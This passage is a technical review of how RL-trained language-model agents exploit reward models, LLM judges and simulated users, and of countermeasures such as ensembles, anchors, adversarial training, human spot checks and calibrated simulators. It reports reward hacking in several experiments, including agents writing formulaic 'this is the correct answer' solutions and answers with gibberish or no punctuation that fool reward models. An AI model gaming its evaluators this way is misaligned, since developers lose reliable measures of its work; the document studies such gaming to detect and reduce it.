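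### An agent trained against four evaluators

A correlated panel might still be hard to exploit, because an agent has to fool most of its members with the same answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) tested this with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model learning school mathematics. An evaluator read the problem and the agent's solution and was asked "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability the evaluator gave to "Yes", and didn't use the correct answers.

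When the agent was its own only evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly as high as with training on the true answers. After much more training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions had become formulaic, repeating the final answer many times or asserting that "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Rentschler and Roberts attribute the exploit to acquiescence bias, a tendency to answer yes.

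They then averaged the log-probabilities of four evaluators: the agent itself and fixed copies of Llama 3.2, SmolLM3 and Mistral Nemo, which come from three other developers. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. The agent again learned to produce the same sort of empty reasoning, and most of the evaluators scored it highly.

Averaging logarithms is a fairly cautious rule, which makes the result more informative. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 0.99 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the average log-probability is −1.16, much lower than the −0.11 from four evaluators at 0.9 each. One very low score therefore reduces the reward sharply, and the agent could keep raising its reward only with solutions that no evaluator scored very low.

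The experiment is limited evidence against ensembles in general. The evaluators were small base models, one of them changed along with the agent, and the published training objective has no KL penalty, which earlier experiments needed for ensembles to work in reinforcement learning. Rentschler and Roberts also didn't try taking the minimum score across the ensemble or penalizing variance.

An agent can even learn to produce agreement itself. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, rewarded models for giving the answer that most of their own samples gave. Only models specialized in mathematics improved. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on science questions got better for a while, then collapsed after 500 steps as it converged on a single output that maximized agreement. This is an extreme case because the agent itself supplied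 the votes. A penalty on disagreement among ensemble members creates a milder version of the same incentive, because an agent can raise its score by finding answers the members agree on, whether or not those answers are right.

### What disagreement does catch

Disagreement is good at exposing errors that only one member of an ensemble makes. Eisenstein and colleagues give an example in which one reward model scored an off-topic reply highly, others did not, and the ensemble corrected the score. Random seeds, data order and label noise all produce such errors, and the gains from ensembles in experiments so far come mainly from removing them.

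Kohli's figures also show that disagreement can be a useful warning. The nine judges were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 items, and the panel was right on 90.9% of those. It was right on only 63.1% of the other 681. If a developer had sent every item with any disagreement to a person, that person would have seen about 251 of the panel's 280 errors, or 90%. However, they would have had to check two thirds of the items, most of which the panel had got right.

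The remaining 29 errors, 2.9% of all the items, were unanimous. That rate may be acceptable to a developer who only wants to label a fixed dataset, but it is a bigger problem when an agent searches for high scores. Suppose 2.9% of an agent's answers to a prompt were bad but rated highly by all the judges. A sample of 32 answers would then contain at least one of them 61% of the time, and a sample of 100 would contain one 95% of the time. Cautious scoring would lower the scores of answers on which the judges differed and leave the unanimous errors at or near the top.

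### Do ensembles practically eliminate overoptimization?

Coste and colleagues concluded in 2023 that cautious ensembles practically eliminate overoptimization in best-of-n. Their measurements support this in the setting they studied, where the gold score did not fall when the ensemble used the minimum score or a variance penalty. But that setting left out much of the error that models share, because the labels came from a gold model with random noise added.

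Eisenstein and colleagues, who used people's preferences, say their results are more negative. Their title describes ensembles as mitigating exploitation without eliminating it. In their experiments, ensembles still clearly beat single reward models, including when the PaLM 2 judge compared the answers, and pretrain ensembles with larger members avoided a measured fall in quality.

However, the measured fall depends on the evaluator. The larger reward model that scored most of these comparisons had learned from the same preference data as the ensembles. When PaLM 2, which had not seen those data, was the judge, win rates dropped in more of the reinforcement-learning runs as the agent moved away from its starting policy. Part of the exploitation had gone undetected because the larger reward model favoured the same outputs as the ensembles.

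## How can shared errors be found or reduced?

The PaLM 2 comparison suggests that developers can deal with shared errors by choosing ensemble members that have less in common, or by checking the ensemble against evidence from outside it.

### Making the members less alike

Models of human judges can make the same mistake because they share pretraining data, an architecture, labellers or labelling instructions. Suppose these sources contribute independently to the error of each model in an ensemble of five, and that each model's error has a total variance of 1. Pretraining data account for 0.2 of it, architecture for 0.1, labellers for 0.2, instructions for 0.1, and random seeds and other causes specific to the model for 0.4. Averaging the five models cuts the variance from any source that differs between them to a fifth, but doesn't reduce the variance from a source they all share.

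| What differs between the five members | Variance of the mean's error | Effective number of judges |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds only | 0.68 | 1.5 |
| Also pretraining data | 0.52 | 1.9 |
| Also architecture | 0.44 | 2.3 |
| Also labellers | 0.28 | 3.6 |
| Also instructions | 0.20 | 5.0 |

The shares are hypothetical, but the pattern holds for any split. Changing one source helps modestly, and most of the benefit comes only when little is still shared.

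The best evidence is on pretraining. Eisenstein and colleagues got clearly larger gains from ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs than from ensembles whose members shared one. Those runs used different samples of the same kind of web text, so the effect of pretraining on different kinds of text is not yet known.

Changing the architecture or the developer seems to help less, since Kohli found judges from different families nearly as correlated as judges from the same one. At those correlations, a panel with an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges if they all came from different families and 2.3 if they all came from the same one. Afrin and Shihab draw no conclusion about whether changing the family helps for reward models, because both of their two-member panels came from a single family. Models from different companies differ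 in their pretraining data, so these results don't isolate the effect of architecture.

There is little direct evidence about labellers, because researchers have usually trained all the members of an ensemble on labels from the same pool. Kohli provides indirect evidence by computing effective votes for people as well as models. The figures for people were 5.79, 4.78 and 4.03 on the three datasets, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. People's mistakes therefore seem to coincide less than models' mistakes do. The comparison favours people, though, because the majority of the human labels set the correct answer, so a mistake that most people make counts as correct.

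Labelling instructions change what a reward model overrates. In the jailbreak test by Siththaranjan and colleagues, the reward model trained on helpfulness labels preferred the harmful answer far more often than the one trained on harmlessness labels. But the two models measure different qualities, so their disagreement needn't mean that either is wrong. A better test would give two groups of labellers differently worded instructions for judging the same quality. For language-model judges, Kohli tried three wordings of the prompt and two temperatures (which control how random a model's output is), and the effective number stayed near two. That is evidence against rewording the prompt for a whole panel, but not against giving each judge its own instructions.

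### An assumption in place of outside evidence

Scores alone can't reveal a shared error without some assumption about how such errors arise. Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, make one. They treat the judges' scores as the result of a hidden quality and of hidden confounders, such as a taste for long answers, that sway several judges at once. For continuous scores, the method has four steps:

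1. Invert the covariance matrix of the judges' scores. The result describes how any two judges' scores move together when the other judges' scores stay fixed.
2. Split this matrix into S − L. S has few non-zero entries and captures direct links between particular judges, and L has low rank and captures hidden factors that influence many judges.
3. Take the strongest direction in L as quality and the others as confounders.
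4. Weight the judges by how strongly the quality direction influences them.

For yes-or-no verdicts, a second version of CARE sorts the judges into three groups that are independent once the hidden factors are known, and analyses products of three scores instead of two. Zhao and colleagues report that CARE reduced aggregation error by up to 26.8% across 12 public benchmarks, but it did no better than the plain mean in the school-mathematics comparison.

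The third step works only if quality is the strongest factor the judges' scores share. That is plausible for answers of mixed quality, but less so for an optimized agent's answers. Suppose quality has a variance of 1 among the starting model's answers and the effect of length has a variance of 0.3. After training, the answers might be about equally good but differ widely in length, and the variances might become 0.2 and 1. Length would then be the strongest shared factor, and CARE would favour the judges most biased towards length. As a fallback, Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated answers or choosing the factor that influences the judges most evenly. The second option would fail when all the judges share the bias.

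CARE's proof for continuous scores has a related limitation. Each hidden factor has a list of how strongly it influences each judge, and the proof assumes that these lists are orthogonal, meaning that if one multiplies two lists judge by judge, the products sum to zero. If better quality and greater length both raise every judge's score, all the products are positive and can't sum to zero. The proof tolerates small departures from orthogonality, but a bias that every judge has in full is a large departure. CARE is therefore better suited to biases that affect only some judges. It would not detect that answer C in the five-model example is overrated, because all five reward models overrate it by the same amount.

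### Why one noisy anchor misleads

An anchor is a quality signal from outside the ensemble, such as fresh human labels, the answer key to a mathematics problem, or a strong judge that the developer has kept out of the ensemble. Subtracting the anchor from a judge's score gives an estimate of that judge's error. But if the anchor is itself off by η on an answer, the estimate for judge j is e_j − η, and every judge's estimate on that answer contains the same η. If η has variance τ² and is independent of the judges' errors,

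Cov(e_j − η, e_k − η) = Cov(e_j, e_k) + τ².

Noise in the anchor looks exactly like an error that the judges share. Suppose four judges have independent errors with variance 1 and the anchor's noise has variance 0.5. When measured against the anchor, the judges' errors appear to have a correlation of 0.5/1.5, or one third, so the panel seems to be worth two independent judges instead of four. The judges' disagreement can't reveal this, because the anchor's noise, η, cancels when one judge's score is subtracted from another's.

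Afrin and Shihab remove the artefact with a second anchor. They measure one judge's error against anchor 1 and the other judge's error against anchor 2. If the anchors' errors η₁ and η₂ average zero and are independent of each other and of the judges' errors, all the extra terms vanish:

E[(e_j − η₁)·(e_k − η₂)] = Cov(e_j, e_k).

In a simulation, the mean of four judges had a true error variance of 0.625. The one-anchor estimate of this variance rose from 0.62 to 1.63 as the anchor's noise variance increased from 0 to 1, while the two-anchor estimate stayed at 0.62.

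The estimate is reliable only if the anchors' errors are independent of each other and of the judges' errors. If the two anchors err in the same direction as each other but not as the judges, the estimate is still too high. If both anchors overrate invented figures as the judges do, subtracting the anchor removes that shared error from the estimate. A language model from another company is therefore a doubtful anchor, and Afrin and Shihab recommend combining anchors that use different mechanisms, such as an exact check and a held-out judge.

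They also compared two held-out reward models, one from the Llama family and one from the Mistral family, as candidate anchors. On school mathematics, their scores had a rank correlation of 0.42. On open-ended prompts the correlation was −0.21, so the two tended to rank answers in opposite orders. The estimated loss from choosing by ensemble score was 4.0 when measured with one and 7.3 with the other. A coding benchmark with exact tests didn't help either, because the small agent failed every test suite, so the tests couldn't distinguish between its answers. Anchors were least reliable on open-ended tasks, which are the tasks that need a model of human judges.

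### A certificate from 80 pairs

Afrin and Shihab built a certificate on the two-anchor method, meaning a bound, computed from data, on how far the ensemble can overrate the answer it selects. For each test prompt they draw two answers. For each anchor, they compute the ensemble's score minus the anchor's score on both answers and take the difference, which removes any offset specific to the prompt. Multiplying the difference for anchor 1 by the difference for anchor 2, averaging over the m prompts and halving the result gives v̂, an estimate of the variance v of the ensemble's error. With probability at least 1 − δ,

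v ≤ v̂ + C₁·C₂·√(log(1/δ)/(2m)),

where C₁ and C₂ are the largest values the two differences can take. When all scores lie between 0 and 1, both are 2.

They applied this to school mathematics, using the exact answer and a reward model as the two anchors. With m = 80 and δ = 0.025, the added margin is 4·√(3.69/160), or 0.61. The median of v̂ was 0.017, so the margin was about 36 times the quantity it was meant to bound. In all 855 combinations of panel, aggregation rule and number of answers, the resulting limit on overrating equalled the largest error possible on the scale, so the certificate was valid but gave a developer no new information.

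The margin shrinks with the square root of m. Reducing it to 0.017 takes 16 × 3.69/(2 × 0.017²) pairs, or about 100,000.

Even that many pairs would only help estimate the variance precisely, and a small variance doesn't rule out large, rare errors. Suppose an ensemble scores 98.3% of answers correctly and gives full marks to the other 1.7%, which are worthless. The variance of its error is about 0.017, the same as in the experiment. A best-of-32 search would find at least one worthless answer 42% of the time. The certificate's formula allows for such cases, and its limit for 32 answers would stay at the top of the scale even if v were known exactly.

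### Random checks by people

Human reviewers can look for the rare errors directly by checking random outputs. Suppose an exploit appears in 5% of the agent's outputs, and a reviewer who sees it recognises it half the time. Each check then catches it with probability 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, and n checks all miss it with probability 0.975ⁿ. This drops below 5% at n = 119, so 119 checks give a 95% chance of at least one catch. A reviewer who always recognised the exploit would need 59. As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance takes about 3/(f·s) checks, where f is the exploit's frequency and s is the reviewer's chance of recognising it.

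An audit that finds no exploit is harder to interpret. After 119 clean checks, the developer can be 95% confident that f·s is below 2.5%, where f is the share of outputs containing the exploit and s is the chance that a check detects it. If s is 50%, then f is below 5%, but if s is only 5%, the exploit could be in nearly half of all outputs.

This is why it matters whether reviewers miss what the models miss. Suppose models and reviewers both miss an exploit 98% of the time. Then s is 0.02, and it takes 2,995 checks to have a 95% chance of catching the exploit at least once. If reviewers never notice it, no number of checks is enough. Adding reviewers helps only if they overlook different outputs. Two reviewers who each recognise the exploit half the time, independently of each other, would both need to check 79 outputs. If they overlook the same cases, they would still need to check 119,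 as many as one reviewer alone. Giving reviewers more time and better information can help far more. For example, a reader can identify an invented figure in a summary by checking it against the source, but not by reading the summary in a hurry.

Developers should also check the outputs on which the models agree. About 9% of the unanimous verdicts in Kohli's panel were wrong, so a reliable reviewer who checked 32 of them at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

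### Labelling the agent's own outputs

Once people have found an exploit, new labels can correct it. After training the agent for a while, the developer asks people to compare samples of its current outputs, adds the comparisons to the preference data and retrains the reward models before continuing. Without these new labels, the reward models would have to extrapolate to the agent's current outputs from comparisons of the starting model's answers.

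A careful labeller's choice changes the reward models much more when it contradicts a confident shared error than when it matches their prediction. The reward models in the earlier example score C about three points above A, so under the Bradley–Terry formula they give C a 95% chance of winning. The training loss on that comparison is 3.05 if the labeller prefers A and 0.05 if the labeller prefers C.

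A developer who picks comparisons by disagreement would pass over this one, because all five models agree about C. Afrin and Shihab tested a version of this method in a small pilot. Over three rounds, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on preference pairs, choosing either the prompts on which the judges disagreed most or random prompts. Selecting by disagreement scored higher with a held-out judge in all three training runs, by 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002, but the 95% interval for the average difference runs from −0.023 to 0.069. The labels also came from the ensemble's mean, so any error the judges shared went into the training data.

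Evidence for relabelling itself is limited. Ono and colleagues found that retraining the reward model as the agent changed gave most of the improvement on summaries that their sign-robust method did. Under the untested formula of Gao and colleagues, going from four rounds of fresh labels to sixteen adds only as much as going from one to four. Relabelling also doesn't remove the labellers' weaknesses, because people as hurried as the original labellers will choose C over A again.

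### Training reward models against an attacker

People's time is expensive, so Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, search for exploits automatically. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a second agent as an attacker. If R₁ is the reward model under attack and R₂ another reward model, the attacker's reward for an answer y is

R₁(y) − λ·R₂(y),

provided that R₁(y) is above the average score of ordinary answers to the same prompt. Otherwise the attacker gets a much lower reward. They set λ between 8 and 12, so the attacker mainly looks for answers that R₂ scores very low while R₁ still scores them above average. They keep the answers with unusually high disagreement, pair each with a good ordinary answer to the same prompt, and label the ordinary answer as preferred. No person looks at these pairs.

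The attack worked on large public reward models. The model preferred the attacker's answer to the ordinary one, while human judges agreed it was worse, in 100% of cases for a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model, 83% for NVIDIA's 70-billion-parameter Llama-Nemotron and 79% for its 340-billion-parameter Nemotron. Simply overoptimizing an agent against the same models succeeded 18–24% of the time. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, Llama-Nemotron to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the largest model to answers without punctuation. Attacks on one Nemotron model didn't work on the other, which suggests the errors were specific to each model, as one would expect of a search that rewards disagreement.

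Language models were less reliable than people at recognising the attacks. People confirmed 83% of the attacks on the Llama-Nemotron reward model, while DeepSeek-R1 confirmed 71% and the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 only 24%. Part of the gap arises because a model's verdict counted only if it stayed the same when the two answers swapped places. But Llama-Nemotron is built on a Llama model, so Llama 3's low figure may also reflect errors that the judge and the reward model share.

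Bukharin and colleagues then added about 1,000 of these pairs to the preference data and retrained the reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attacker could no longer find successful attacks. With real preference data, agents kept improving for two to three times as many training steps as with an ordinary reward model. Training was more stable than with an ensemble's mean or its mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation. In the gold-model setting, the agent's best score rose only slightly, and the main benefit was a later and smaller decline. The procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made results worse, perhaps because the attacks resemble one another.

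A test in the same gold-model setting compared disagreement between two reward models with answer quality. On ordinary answers, the correlation between disagreement and quality was −0.05, so a penalty on disagreement would mostly have added noise. On the attacker's answers it was −0.70, so disagreement is informative when it is extreme.

Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker can't find shared errors. In the five-model example, with the first reward model as R₁, the fifth as R₂ and λ = 10, answer B earns the attacker 4 − 10 × (−1) = 14 points and answer C earns it 5 − 10 × 5 = −45. The attacker moves towards B and away from C, so when it stops finding attacks, the developer has learned nothing about answers like C.

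### Training a simulator against the agent that exploits it

The attacker would find C if it could compare the reward model with the truth. Dann and colleagues use such a comparison in their method for learned simulators, which they describe as a game between two players. One player chooses a policy π, and the other chooses a simulator M̂ of the real environment M. They aim for

min over M̂ of max over π of |V_π(M) − V_π(M̂)|,

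where V_π is the total reward that the policy earns. The policy player looks for the behaviour on which the simulator's prediction is furthest from reality, and the simulator player corrects it there.

The best simulator in this game doesn't have to be the most realistic one. If a television shows static in the background of a robot's environment, a simulator trained for predictive accuracy uses much of its capacity to model the static. A simulator that left out the static would predict every policy's reward just as well.

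Dann and colleagues prove that searching all policies for the worst case is equivalent to an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem in which the reward at each step is the simulator's estimated error there. The solution shows where to collect new real data, and they prove that alternating between the search and retraining converges. They also bound the average gap between predicted and real reward by the simulator's prediction losses, but the bound is loose for long tasks. If each step counts 0.99 times as much as the one before and gives a reward of at most 1, the total reward cannot exceed 100, yet the bound multiplies a square root containing the losses by 990. In simulated control tasks, their method reduced prediction error in the regions that matter by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2, and policies trained only in simulation did nearly as well in the real environment as the best possible ones.

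Dann and colleagues say that the framework also applies to reward models for language models. The real environment is then a person's judgement, and each evaluation of V_π(M) requires people to rate the agent's outputs. The game becomes a form of relabelling in which an adversary chooses which outputs people rate. This process can find errors that every reward model shares, unless the raters make them too. Their experiments didn't include human judgements.

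### Calibrating simulated people to real ones

A further option is to accept the model's error, measure it on questions where real people's answers are known, and report results with a margin that covers it. Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, do this for surveys in which a language model plays the respondents. With k simulated answers to a yes-or-no question, their interval for the share of real people who would say yes is

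ȳ ± z·s·√(C/k),

where ȳ is the simulated share, s the standard deviation of the answers, z the usual normal multiplier (1.96 for 95%), and C a factor above 1 that widens the interval.

Choosing k, the number of simulated answers, is difficult. In the paper's illustration, 40% of real people would say yes, but the model's simulated people say yes 60% of the time. With six or fewer simulated answers, the interval is too wide to be useful. With 18 or more, it is so narrow around 60% that it excludes the true value of 40%. Adding simulated respondents reduces sampling noise but not the model's bias, and the same is true of adding correlated judges.

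Huang and colleagues choose k using a set of calibration questions that real people have already answered. For each k, they count how often the simulated interval misses the real sample's average. They then take the largest k for which the miss rate is at most α/2 at that k and every smaller k. The target miss rate is α, but they halve it because the real sample's average is uncertain. When the interval misses the true share, the sample average falls on the side of the truth farther from the interval about half the time, so the interval misses it too. The observed miss rate may therefore be only half the real one.

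The chosen k divided by C estimates how many real respondents the model is worth. On 385 questions about social and political opinions, GPT-4o was worth about 58 people, the most of the eight models tested. On 412 school-mathematics questions, where the models had to predict how many pupils would answer correctly, every model was worth about 20 or fewer. For a yes-or-no question with an even split, 58 real respondents give a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, and 20 give about 22. All eight models are older than the strongest ones of late 2026, which may give different results.

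A developer who scores an agent with simulated opinions can use the lower end of such an interval as a cautious score that allows for the model's bias as well as its noise. The proof guarantees coverage on average over questions, and the guarantee is weaker when there are few calibration questions. With the 231 questions in each of the opinion experiment's calibration sets, the proof guarantees only about 86% coverage for a 95% target, although the measured miss rates were close to the target rate of 5% or below it. The proof also assumes that new questions resemble the calibration questions. An agent that tries many wordings and keeps the one that simulated respondents like best selects for cases where the model's bias is unusually large, and the interval no longer has its stated coverage in those cases.

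## Do these methods work when the human model is a simulated user?

A simulated survey respondent answers one question at a time. A simulated user in a conversation answers, reads the agent's next message and answers again, so the agent can influence the model that helps determine its score. Developers use simulated users of this kind to train agents for customer service, tutoring and general assistance.

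### What changes when the human model talks back

Unlike a reward model, a simulated user determines how the conversation continues. In reinforcement learning terms, *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) treats the conversation so far as the state, the agent's message as the action, and the user as the rule that produces the next state. An error in a simulated user therefore changes the rest of the conversation, whereas an error in a reward model distorts the score of one answer. The agent can learn which messages trigger errors in the simulated user.

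An agent can exploit a simulated user even when an exact check scores the result. Suppose an agent has to cancel the right order for a customer, and a program compares the final database with the correct one. Flattery can't change the outcome of that comparison, but the simulated customer has the details of the task in its instructions. If certain questions make it reveal them all, the agent can learn to ask those questions and never learn to help a customer who has forgotten the order number. In *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) observed that language models given only a prompt to play a user accepted wrong answers and revealed the correct answer too early.

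Small errors also add up over a conversation. Suppose 5% of simulated replies depart from what a real user would have written. If the departures are independent, 40% of ten-turn conversations contain at least one, and the rest of each of those conversations is one that the real user would not have had. For a given agent, Wang, Yuan and colleagues prove that the gap between the total reward with simulated and with real users is at most

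R_max · Σ (H − i)·δᵢ, summed over turns i = 0 to H − 1,

where H is the number of turns, R_max is the largest reward for one turn, and δᵢ measures how far the simulated distribution of the user's next reply is from the real one. Early errors carry the most weight because they affect every later turn. If R_max is 1 and δ is 0.1 at every turn, the bound is 1.5 points for five turns, 5.5 for ten and 21 for twenty. Twenty turns can earn at most 20 points, so by then the bound is nearly useless. The quadratic growth comes from adding up a reward for every turn. If the agent gets a single score at the end, the same argument gives R_max·Σδᵢ, which grows only in proportion to the length.

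As with other learned simulators, the δᵢ can be much larger for an agent that seeks out the simulator's weak spots than for the agents the developer used to check it.

### An agent that overfits to a predictable customer

In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested how an agent exploits a simulated user when the reward is exact. Their agents serve customers by changing records in a database, and the reward depends on how close the records are to the correct final state. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer, at temperature 0.1 in one version and 1.0 in the other. Its output at 0.1 is nearly deterministic. If the model gives two possible next words probabilities of 60% and 40% at temperature 1.0, it picks the first one 98% of the time at 0.1.

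The 32-billion-parameter agent trained with the predictable customer gained reward faster and reached a higher level than the one trained with the varied customer. Zeng and colleagues then tested both agents on τ²-Bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers. With GPT-4.1 as the customer, the first agent's score on the retail tasks peaked after about 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer, its score stayed high throughout. The score of the agent trained with the varied customer held steady or improved with GPT-4.1, and it eventually overtook the other agent.

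This result has the same shape as the overoptimization curves of Gao and colleagues, with a second simulator in place of the gold model. It is good evidence that the agent had learned habits specific to DeepSeek-V3.2. The comparison can't detect habits that work on both language models but would fail with people, because those habits would raise the score in every test.

The remedy here was randomization rather than pessimism. The training did not penalise outcomes for being uncertain. The agent still maximised its average reward, but over a wider range of customer behaviour, so a trick that needed one exact reply worked less often. Average reward can still favour an agent that fails badly with some users. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time with four kinds of user and 10% with a fifth averages 74%, which beats an agent that succeeds 70% of the time with all five, although a worst-case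 rule would choose the second agent.

Raising the temperature also leaves the simulator's underlying tendencies in place. If the model is too cooperative at temperature 0.1, it probably still is at 1.0, with more varied wording. For future work, Zeng and colleagues suggest using different models to play the user, a range of personas, and users who interrupt or make mistakes.

### Scoring an agent on a panel of simulated users

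Applying pessimism to simulated users requires a number that varies between them, and their replies don't supply one. If one simulated customer writes "thanks, that's perfect" and another repeats the complaint, there is no variance to subtract, and the two conversations then diverge. Simulated users therefore can't all score the same conversation the way several reward models can score the same answer. Instead, each can hold its own conversations with the same agent, and the developer can compare the outcomes.

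Write V_j(π) for the average outcome of agent π with simulated user j over a set of tasks. With k users, the main options are:

- average: (V₁(π) + … + V_k(π))/k
- worst case: the lowest of the V_j(π)
- lower quantile: the average of the lowest few, for example the lowest three of nine

The guarantee for lower bounds also holds for simulated users if, for every agent that training could produce, at least one simulated user gives a V_j no higher than the agent's result with real people. When the outcome is a success rate, the values from different simulated users share a scale and a zero point, unlike the scores from different reward models.

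Estimating the worst case takes many conversations, though. Suppose nine simulated users are equally good, the agent succeeds half the time with each, and the developer runs 100 conversations per user. Each estimated success rate then has a standard error of 5 points, and the lowest of the nine is on average about 7 points below the true rate. Taking the lowest outcome on each task underestimates the agent even more. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time with every user would succeed with all nine on only 4% of tasks if the outcomes were independent. Averaging over the users avoids this problem, and it needs no more conversations than training on a single simulator if the developer picks a user at random for each conversation.

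Differences between simulators can be large. In a robustness check, *HAS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with a simulated person, kept the GPT-4.1 agent and the tasks fixed and changed only the model that played the person. The agent's success rate ranged from 26.7% to 40.0% across four simulators, and the lowest score was nearly 6 points below the average of about 32.5%.

Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, tested agents on a larger panel of simulated users. They first trained a 9-billion-parameter simulator, also called MIMESIS, on human conversations and on people's own reports of what they were thinking, and rewarded it for 13 realistic behaviours, such as leaving a preference unstated or adding requirements late. They then trained 8-billion-parameter agents with either GPT-5.5 or MIMESIS as the user. A third version added notes from a coaching model, which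 read the simulated user's private thoughts and suggested how the agent could have done better. In the test, nine other models played the user across eight environments. The paper reports the average over the panel, and the other two columns below come from its results for each user.

| User in training | Average of nine | Average of lowest three | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 26.1 | 25.0 | 24.5 |
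| MIMESIS | 29.5 | 28.1 | 27.2 |
| MIMESIS with coaching | 31.1 | 29.8 | 29.7 |

All three rules rank the agents in the same order, so a developer using them to choose an agent would have gained nothing from pessimism. The agents had never trained with any of the nine users, so they had little opportunity to exploit any one of them. The choice of rule would matter more if the panel supplied the training reward.

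The lowest score in a panel may also reflect a fault in the simulator. The agent trained with MIMESIS without coaching got its lowest score with Claude Opus 5, which refused to play its role in some of the persuasion tasks. Training on the minimum would have pushed the agent to cope with these refusals. *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (2026) deals with a related problem in deliberately difficult users. No agent can succeed with a user who never says what they want, so the method discards any conversation in which the simulated user abandons its assigned goal, and retries up to 15 times. Even with this restriction, the difficult users lowered agents' success rates. The paper uses them to test agents, but they could also serve in a worst-case panel.

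A panel of simulated users can vary the persona as well as the model. Taking the lowest result across personas, such as a patient customer and an impatient one, is a decision about fairness, as it was for groups of labellers. A developer who only wants protection against the models' errors can take the lowest result across models for each persona, then average those results over the personas.

### How far simulated users are from real ones

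Taking the worst case over a panel of simulated users protects the developer only if at least one of them is as hard to satisfy as a real person. Phan and colleagues tested this with a fixed GPT-5.5 agent on τ-bench, an earlier benchmark of the same kind as τ²-Bench. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with real people, but in 82.4% to 84.4% when each of three frontier models played the user.

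The three simulators differed by 2 points but overrated the agent by about 20. The lowest estimate from a panel of the three would be 82.4%, still almost 19 points too high, and a penalty for their disagreement would be tiny. Reward models share errors in the same way, and the error is visible here because the outcome was also measured with people. The likely cause is that all three models learned to be helpful assistants and remain cooperative and explicit when they play a customer.

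Weaker models underestimated the agent's success rate. It was 47.6% and 48.7% with two small Qwen3.5 models that had no training as simulators. Adding them to the panel would make the worst case a valid lower bound, but 16 points below the human figure. The average over all five would be about 69%, which is close to the human figure only because the overestimates and underestimates happen to cancel in this mixture.

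*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found systematic differences between simulated and real users in how much information they disclose, how ambiguous and frustrated they are, and how hard they make the task. It introduced an index of these differences, which Phan and colleagues computed for newer models. For each measured feature, the index compares the simulator's value M with the human value H:

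100 · 2·min(M, H)/(M + H).

If 30% of people complain after a mistake and 10% of simulated users do, the score is 50. A separate calibration error is the average gap between an agent's success rates with simulated and real users, across groups of tasks of similar difficulty.

| Simulated user | Communication style | Disclosing information | Clarifying | Reacting to errors | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
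| GPT-5.5 | 55.2 | 89.8 | 74.5 | 82.8 | 0.188 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59.8 | 85.7 | 67.9 | 71.4 | 0.192 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 48.1 | 88.5 | 70.4 | 60.5 | 0.208 |
| Osim-8B (trained simulator) | 62.1 | 85.9 | 77.1 | 90.5 | 0.135 |
| MIMESIS-9B | 51.8 | 87.6 | 75.8 | 92.5 | 0.069 |
| Agreement between human annotators | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 0.081 |

MIMESIS has the lowest calibration error but scores below two of the frontier models on style, so sounding like a person and being as hard to serve as a person are separate properties. Being as hard to serve matters more for scoring agents. These averages come from conversations with agents that hadn't trained against the simulators, and training against them might widen the gaps.

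### Do more realistic simulators produce better agents?

Suh and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether training with a simulated user helps real ones. They trained copies of the same 3-billion-parameter assistant and changed only the simulated user. One simulator was a language model prompted to play a user with a given goal. Another, from the same base model, was trained further on what people wrote in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Two language-model judges scored each conversation, and the reward was their average score. Afterwards, 283 people talked to the assistants and compared them in pairs.

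The assistant trained with the role-playing simulator beat the original in 50.6% of comparisons (±4.2), although its training reward had risen. The one trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% (±3.8) against the original and 57.3% (±3.8) against the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator. Training with the role-playing simulator failed to improve the assistant, but it did not cause the fall in quality seen in severe overoptimization. Suh and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to the mismatch between role-played and real users.

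A benchmark built from real conversations, with language models as judges, made it possible to compare more simulators. The table shows the share of comparisons that each trained assistant won against the original.

| Simulated user in training | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Role-playing | 55.4 |
| Role-playing, with real opening messages | 59.9 |
| Role-playing, with random personas | 61.3 |
| Fine-tuned on real users | 68.4 |
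| Fine-tuned on real users, larger model | 75.0 |

Random personas did no better than real opening messages in a direct comparison (51.0%, ±2.8). A larger role-playing model made little difference, but a larger fine-tuned simulator clearly helped. In this experiment, data from real people therefore contributed more than variety did.

Suh and colleagues also swapped the simulators at test time. Assistants trained with role-playing users did much worse with the fine-tuned simulator, while the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator did well with unfamiliar role-playing users. The researchers suggest such swaps as an inexpensive substitute for testing on people, which supports using a panel of simulators as a check. The swap revealed the problem because one simulator was grounded in human behaviour. A panel of three frontier models prompted to play users might have missed it.

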